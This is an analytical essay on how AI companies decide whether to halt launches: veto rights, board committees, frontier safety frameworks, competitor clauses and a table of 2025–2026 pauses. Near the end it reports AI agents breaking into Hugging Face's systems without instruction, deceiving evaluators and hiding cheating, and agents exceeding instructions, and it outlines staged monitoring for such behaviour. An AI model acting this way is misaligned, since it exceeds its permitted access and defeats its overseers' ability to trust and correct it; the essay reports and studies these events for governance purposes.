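Stop authority, the recognised power to halt a launch, does little good if the person who holds it also has to meet the launch date. Lawrence Mulloy had to deliver the space shuttle's boosters on schedule and also decide whether they were fit to fly, and he kept waiving his own launch constraint on the booster seals.

After NASA lost Columbia in 2003, the accident board recommended that different people run the shuttle programme and control its technical standards. An independent technical authority would own the standards, and only it could waive them, so programme managers could not exempt their own hardware from a limit. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

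AI companies also have bodies that review launches. Some can only advise, so a chief executive who disagrees can launch anyway.

### Rules for stopping and overruling

Most of the ethics staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study were advisers, who have to persuade the person in charge to stop a launch. A veto would let an adviser block the launch unless the person in charge persuaded them to allow it.

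A veto also has a drawback, because its holder may block a harmless product without bearing the lost revenue. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the veto to breaches of a threshold it has already published. A safety officer who merely dislikes a product would then have to argue against the launch as any other employee would.

A veto's strength also depends on who can dismiss its holder or cut her budget. A safety chief who reports to the head of product has much the same problem as NASA's safety staff, who depended for funding on the activities they checked. Reporting to the board is better, but the directors then need a way to learn about risks besides asking the chief executive.

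The people who build a model know it best and may have to run many of the tests. They should not also choose the threshold or decide whether an ambiguous result breaches it, since they usually want to launch. The board can approve the threshold before anyone has results, and people without a launch date to meet can judge ambiguous results.

The burden of proof matters most when reviewers have not yet reached a conclusion. In NASA's poll before a launch, every controller has to answer "go", so one who says nothing holds up the launch. If managers may proceed without waiting for a review, a reviewer's silence lets the launch go ahead, and managers can get past a slow reviewer by setting an early date.

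Some overrides are reasonable. For example, a new model may fix a dangerous fault in the one already on sale, so waiting would do more harm than launching. But whoever overrides an objection should have to explain why in a signed statement. Before Challenger's launch, such a statement would have had to mention the engineers' 53°F limit, which never reached the launch director. The board should receive the statement before the launch, because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

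A company also has to decide how many people can veto a launch. Suppose three reviewers, who make their mistakes independently, each object to 70% of unsafe launches and 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can stop a launch, they stop 97% of unsafe launches (1 − 0.3³) but also 27% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). If stopping a launch takes a majority, they stop 78% of unsafe launches and only 3% of safe ones. Giving each reviewer a veto makes sense when an unsafe launch would be far worse than an unnecessary delay, as with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

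These figures apply only if each reviewer works as hard as they would alone. If each relies on the other two and recognises only 30% of unsafe launches, the three together stop 66% (1 − 0.7³), which is fewer than one diligent reviewer would. They may do worse still if they all read the same flawed report, because they will tend to miss the same things.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk using the "three lines of defence" model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product teams, who build the AI system and manage its risks. The second line, which includes risk managers and lawyers, gives them expert help and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the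 board instead of to management.

None of the three lines automatically has a veto. Risk managers can challenge a launch and auditors can warn the directors, but the executives and the board still decide. The model is therefore more useful for ensuring that someone has examined each risk than for settling who can stop a launch.

The three lines of defence model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted it. However, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff often lack the independence or expertise to challenge the people who earn the profits, and may see only what those people choose to show them. They also say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which is the same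 problem as having three reviewers who rely on each other. For a similar reason, Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risk between executives.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for the third line in particular. Outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives. A chief risk officer can report to them on the size of the risks, and a head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that report. An auditor might find that the people who tested a model had also built it and had played down a worrying result. Staff may also follow a safety framework only superficially, because a pause would be extremely costly and they have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

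Internal auditors could also receive reports from employees. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the auditors, who do not answer to him, and they could inform the board without making sensitive information public. A named contact might also make it easier for employees to bypass a supervisor, because they would be following a procedure.

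Internal audit has weaknesses of its own. Executives can influence auditors informally, and few people know both auditing and AI. An audit can also delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws in this work that would have taken weeks or months more to correct. He argues that such a delay could have been in the company's interest, since a rushed release can damage its finances and reputation.

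### Who can block a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI separates advising on a launch from the power to block it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot hold up a launch by withholding its recommendation, which OpenAI calls a "filibuster".

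The group may recommend a launch only if it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so in principle the burden of proof is on those who want to launch. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. But the chief executive can accept the remaining risk without the group's agreement, even if those who want to launch have not met the burden of proof.

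OpenAI commits to recording the group's reasoning, giving employees a summary on request and publishing its own reasoning for major launches. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework. These protections are useful, but the framework does not specifically require the chief executive to sign a statement when he overrules the group, or to send one to the board before the launch.

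The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The restructuring, in October 2025, turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on several conditions, including that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

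The committee seems to have used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can affect a launch date. But executives have little reason to resist a delay of a few days, so the testimony would be more informative if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

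Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members serve part-time, has its own staff. OpenAI also has not published a definition of the "safety and security" decisions that the committee oversees. The group questions how much the committee knew about the events that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". Part-time directors can hardly make such decisions in time, so the staff on duty also need the authority to stop a test.

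Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then became the second and joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. When these nine directors consider delaying a launch, they have to set aside the interests of shareholders in a company they also help to run.

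Both bodies depend on other people's reports about a model. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, it presented this as its own conclusion and mentioned neither the advisory group nor the committee. It could easily have said who approved the launch and whether anyone objected.

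### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's safety policy, and staff can report possible violations through an anonymous channel. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which examines the version adopted in February 2026, the officer has a duty of oversight but no explicit veto.

When Anthropic decides to proceed partly because a model would add little to the risk that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve its risk report. They can therefore block a launch that depends on this argument. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board's approval for every model above a certain level of capability.

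According to Fortune's account of the October 2026 filing in which Anthropic set out its plans to go public, the Trust also elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven founders jointly control a share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, which should make it easier for Anthropic to delay a launch that investors want.

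This arrangement gives less protection if the founders, who include chief executive Dario Amodei, want to launch. The Trust could replace directors who approved an unsafe launch, but probably not before the model was on sale. Choosing directors lets the Trust influence many future decisions, but it is a poor substitute for being able to stop a particular launch.

Schuett described Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. In December 2025, METR found that Google DeepMind's safety policy, like the 11 others it compared, included plans for some kind of oversight. Neither account shows that the council can block a launch, which takes more authority than reviewing models.

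### The dispute over the Deployment Safety Board

A company can also avoid a review by launching before the reviewers have seen the product. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it and OpenAI had established processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Models that met certain capability thresholds would go to the board for review before their first release, and Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through this review.

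The New Yorker published a different account in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through its Bing search engine in 2022 without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

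Some of this fits earlier reporting. In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described evidence that Microsoft had been publicly testing the chatbot the previous November, and that it was already behaving strangely. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the wider launch, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. But that warning concerned the chatbot's quality and is not evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board.

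Microsoft has defended its preparations in general terms. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post quoted by Semafor that the company's researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the chatbot's potential harms and worked to reduce them. This may be true, but it does not show whether the joint board approved the test in India. Neither does Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because the review could have taken place after the test and before the wider release.

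If The New Yorker's account is right, the board had no effective way to keep a model off Bing, which Microsoft ran. A company can make a review harder to skip by programming its release system to reject a model until a named reviewer enters an approval. An executive could still order someone to bypass the system, but the system would keep a record, and the executive could not later claim to have forgotten to ask for approval.

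### Would a veto let product teams disown safety?

If a separate body has the final say on safety, product teams may start to treat safety as that body's job, building whatever they like and submitting it for approval. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed IBM developers who already described risks that they considered other teams' responsibility. A reviewer who first sees a product shortly before launch also has little chance to make it safer and may only be able to reject it.

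Sharing responsibility for safety without giving anyone a veto causes a different problem, which is that nobody has to answer for a particular launch. If a known fault harms users, the ethics staff can say they warned the product managers, and the managers can say they consulted the ethics staff.

A veto probably encourages product teams to disown safety if a safety team runs all the tests, writes the case for launching and then rules on it, because the product team has little left to do. If the product team has to produce the evidence and the veto holder only judges it, the product team risks its own launch date by neglecting safety. Google's error budgets give developers a similar reason to care about reliability. A narrow veto of this kind seems better than no veto, at least for breaches that could lead to a catastrophe.

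Formal power may still not be enough to stop a launch. Schuett recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and that some of the directors responsible had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. They had the legal power to dismiss him but not enough support to make the decision last. A committee that blocks an important launch could face a similar revolt, especially if employees expect their shares to lose value. Staff are more likely to accept the decision if they have already seen the committee delay smaller launches and explain why.

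## What do AI companies promise to do at a threshold, and do the promises distort the testing?

AI companies usually put their rules for when to stop a launch in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. Some companies promise to stop developing a model that crosses a threshold, others promise only to hold back its launch, and many leave themselves a lot of room to decide at the time.

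### What twelve companies promised

METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a launch and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both, and one, Cohere, had neither.

| Company | Halts a launch | Halts development | Trigger and wording in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Withdraws a model if it can provide neither the required safeguards nor an interim substitute; pauses training of comparable models until security is adequate |
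| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No launch at the High level until risks are "sufficiently minimized"; at Critical, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Proceeds if, for example, it judges that safeguards have brought the risk to "an appropriate level" |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | "Do not release" at high risk; "Stop development" at a critical risk it cannot reduce |
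| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Pauses both if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Restricts the launch if protection against misuse falls short; pauses development if security falls short |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No launch above a threshold until it has added "appropriate additional safeguards" |
| xAI | Yes | No | Launches if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK |
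| Naver | Yes | No | Launches only if safeguards "have proven effective" |
| Magic | No | Yes | Halts if a model passes a coding benchmark before tests for dangerous capabilities are ready |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Has mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" |
| Cohere | No | No | None |

A "yes" in this table can mean very different things. Microsoft's promise covers both launches and development, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. NVIDIA names no condition. Unusually, xAI gives numbers that an outsider could check, but its limit on honesty would allow a model to be dishonest 49 times out of 100.

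Meta's procedure also lets it change the limit when a model is close to it. If a model seems to make a catastrophic scenario possible, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. This may be good risk analysis, but a limit is weaker if the company can change it at that point.

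### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model reaches the High level if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical if they present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm". In biology, for example, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In AI research, one sign of a Critical model is that it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace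 for several months.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before launch for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. For each kind of Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if they are not yet in place, although elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk during development.

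In April 2025, OpenAI had not written the Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical while the rewrite was still unfinished.

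OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, outlines safeguards for research, internal use and launch, but the company does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December. It therefore worked out much of what it would require for its first Critical model while that model was on hold, when a company has the most reason to set weaker requirements.

### How the frameworks scored

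*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies could improve a lot by copying each other, since one that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

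The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Like Boisjoly, an employee who believes a model has breached the policy may therefore have only an opinion to support the claim.

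Stelling and colleagues graded companies on whether they had written commitments down, but a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Companies also scored higher if they specified safeguards in advance, which is sensible in aviation but harder in AI, where nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. The low scores are stronger evidence that outsiders cannot predict what these companies will do than that the companies are reckless.

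### Clauses about competitors

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies took rivals' models into account in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's references were vague and might cover little more than models that anyone can already download.

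OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival.

Under Meta's threshold, a model counts as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies' models could each help with the same attack, neither would be critical, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

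The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, which assumes that criminals do go elsewhere. In an invented example, two companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests. One blocks 99% of them and the other 90%, so 10 + 100 = 110 get through. If the stricter company then invokes its clause and lowers its rate to 91%, still above its rival's, 90 + 100 = 190 get through. The total would have stayed the same only if everyone with a dangerous request had already moved to the rival's model.

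Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that people who want to misuse AI would all use the most dangerous model. People may not know which model that is, may find it inconvenient to switch, or may get more out of two weakly protected models than one. The argument that another weakly protected model adds little risk is even weaker for accidents, which become more likely as more people use such a model, and for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

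A company that struggles to assess its own model also has to judge a rival's from outside. It may overestimate what the rival's model can do or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret, and either mistake would make it more likely to lower its own protection. If several companies lower their protection in turn, each small reduction becomes the baseline for the next, much as NASA's engineers judged each damaged O-ring against the last. The researchers point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

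### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund recount that the company described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

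Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover cases where another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

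Anthropic's public record of policy changes (2026) also includes several smaller adjustments. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and the new version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic argued that rushing produces worse tests, which is probably true. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it took effect eight days before the company announced it was activating ASL-3.

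Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026. It kept a commitment to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It turned many of the stricter requirements for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

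Anthropic amended the policy three more times by the end of May, but none of the amendments restored the promise. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

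Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, the US government had done little about AI safety, and the highest requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called the top level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the missing safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

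Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but later became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to launch a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would still largely be grading its own work. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not keep. Anthropic had also left its existing safeguards in place.

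Critics saw a broken promise. Anthropic responds that it had always been able to revise the policy and that the commitment had always been conditional. This is accurate but not very convincing, because the company described the whole policy in terms of the commitment not to train or deploy, and put the competitor clause in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Anthropic at least made the change openly, gave its reasons, and acted before a model had clearly triggered the commitment. That is better than finding an exception just before a launch, but the company no longer has a rule requiring a delay when a threshold is breached.

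### Pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy was that it discouraged honest testing. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. That would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

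Karnofsky's testimony is valuable because he saw the process from inside and was admitting something unflattering about his employer. But he had also been pushing for the revision for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. His reassurance is weaker evidence than his complaint, because the people best placed to say whether a decision was reasonable are the ones who made it under pressure.

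Pressure can affect a result without anyone lying. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, but each run of a test has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the team responds to each worrying result by looking for flaws in the test and running it again, up to three runs in total, the chance of clearing the model rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Each repeat may be easy to justify because tests do have flaws, but looking for them only when the result is unwelcome biases the outcome.

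Weak testing can have the same effect. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models by much. Haste or inexperience could explain the omissions as well as bias could.

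A more troubling case came in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold, set at roughly the higher of the two. Crossing the lower one would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks, not a pause, and the company had already published a report on sabotage risks that covered some of the same ground, but it still changed the threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

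Evidence from medicine suggests that deadlines can affect safety decisions even when the people deciding have nothing to sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for deciding on new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems afterward than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and difficult cases may take longer to decide, which could also explain the pattern. If the finding is right, an AI company has more reason for concern than the FDA, because it tests its own product against a date it chose for commercial reasons.

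In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, though the company said it had not cut corners. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time than it had for earlier models. Automation can make testing faster without making it worse. But someone who finds an ambiguous result a few days before a launch has no time to resolve it, and will probably have to choose between delaying the launch and calling the result reassuring.

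### Can companies make the findings more honest?

The simplest remedy is to apply the stricter safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that it needed to. Nine months later, after a large and expensive trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was low or that it was high. If the company had waited for proof, it might have launched several models without the safeguards.

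This worked partly because Anthropic could readily put the required safeguards in place. It had developed filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. At the next level, the same rule might have required a pause of years. People would then have fought as hard over whether they could rule out a breach as over the breach itself. The rule reduces the pressure on testers only if the company can readily implement the safeguards it triggers.

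Safety margins have a similar weakness. If a company retests after every fourfold increase in training scale, and each test shows that the model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase, no model should cross the threshold unnoticed between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

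A margin works better when crossing it has a mild consequence. OpenAI sets warning levels on its automated tests in advance, and if a model exceeds one, the Safety Advisory Group can order a more thorough investigation. Few people have much to lose from an extra investigation, provided there is time for one before the launch. The group still bases its conclusion on a broad judgement of all the evidence, not on the warning level alone.

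Independent testers have no launch date to meet. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which matter because testers who depend on a company for access have their own reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted its report. Karnofsky explained that suitable reviewers were hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

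Anthropic's own remedy was a Risk Report that is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is, and whose conclusions never automatically stop a launch. This should make it easier for the people writing it to be candid, but it also removes much of what made the finding matter. Williams and Freund point out that a report which called the risk unacceptable and still justified the launch would cause less of a stir than a broken promise to pause.

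A company could instead keep the promised consequence but have one group test the model and a separate body apply the rule. The testers would report whether the model had crossed the threshold, and their pay and promotion would not depend on the answer. They would set the number of tests in advance and publish all the results, including any they thought flawed. Everyone would still know the consequences of a bad result, so the pressure would remain, but it would be harder to act on and easier to notice.

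A company also has some control over how long a breach delays a launch. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. If the safeguards are nearly ready when the result arrives, the tester is asking for a delay of perhaps a few weeks. Her colleagues will examine the result much more critically if nobody has started on the safeguards, because the company would then have to stop until it had invented them.

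## What have AI companies done when their limits were reached?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made about a dozen public decisions to add safeguards, delay a launch, pause development, limit a release or cancel a model for safety reasons. Thresholds in their published policies prompted only a few of these. More often, the company was reacting to an incident, or its leaders held back a model when no written rule required it.

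AI companies first train a model on large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Date | Company and model | What prompted the decision | What stopped | How long | What allowed, or would allow, work to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Threshold: Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards | Nothing | No announced delay | Launch with the safeguards |
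| July 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | Judgement: a wish for more safety tests | Launch | Until August 2025 | Further testing |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Judgement: the model's skill at cyberattacks | General launch | Open-ended | Limited release to selected partners |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Request from the US government | General launch | Until a later, wider launch | Government clearance for early customers |
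| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, newest models | Incident: the Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models meant for launch | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Threshold: Critical cyber capability not ruled out | Launch, and internal work without stricter security | Launch on 3 September; internal pauses varied | Each activity had to meet the new security requirements |
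| August 2026 | OpenAI, future versions of Astra | Incident and threshold | Largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, unreleased models | Incident: two cases reported in late July | Training | Several weeks | Anthropic added controls on agents' actions and internet access |
| 25–26 September 2026 | OpenAI, most capable models | Incident: agents exceeding their instructions | Training, evaluation and use of tools | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
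| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement: worse than its predecessor on two evaluations | Launch | Permanently | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, new frontier models | Judgement: filters against misuse below standard | General launch | Open-ended | Better filters |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, a frontier model | Judgement: testing and controls unfinished | Full internal use | Temporary | More testing, stronger monitoring |
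| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, its next model | Judgement: security and alignment below a new standard | Pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress |

### Precautions before the summer of 2026

The precaution with Claude Opus 4 was easy for Anthropic to take because the stricter safeguards were ready. OpenAI prepared in a similar way a month later, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It said in August 2026 that it had strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and worked with outside experts. As far as is publicly known, neither threshold kept a finished product off the market, so these cases do not show whether either company would delay a launch to build a safeguard it lacked.

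OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025. Extra testing was more valuable for this model than for a hosted one, because engineers cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic chose a limited release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Selected partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. A limited release is easier for a company to accept than a delay, because the company keeps some customers and learns from how they use the model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so no rule forced its leaders to make this choice.

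OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol for a different reason. The Trump administration had asked it to, and customers at first needed clearance from the US government, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

### Astra and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test without being told to. According to 观察者网's *入侵美澳政府网站！OpenAI暂停最先进模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents also deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI was dealing with both that August, and its pauses overlapped.

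OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, and engineers then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for launch. During the pause, it hardened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and expanded its monitoring.

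Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products during the pause in training. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lost weeks of training may well have cost more, but OpenAI gave no figure.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The next day it announced stricter security requirements for work with Astra, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's files. Any internal work that did not meet these requirements had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model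 specifically because of cyber concerns.

Each activity could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met the requirements. They prioritized research on safety and alignment (making AI behave as intended). On 18 August, a significant number of activities were still on hold. Stopping only some activities limits the disruption, much as Toyota stops one section of an assembly line rather than the whole factory. But the company has to judge correctly which activities are secure, because any it wrongly considers secure will continue.

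OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It first trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

### What the new monitoring does, and what it costs

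The monitoring OpenAI introduced that August works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning.

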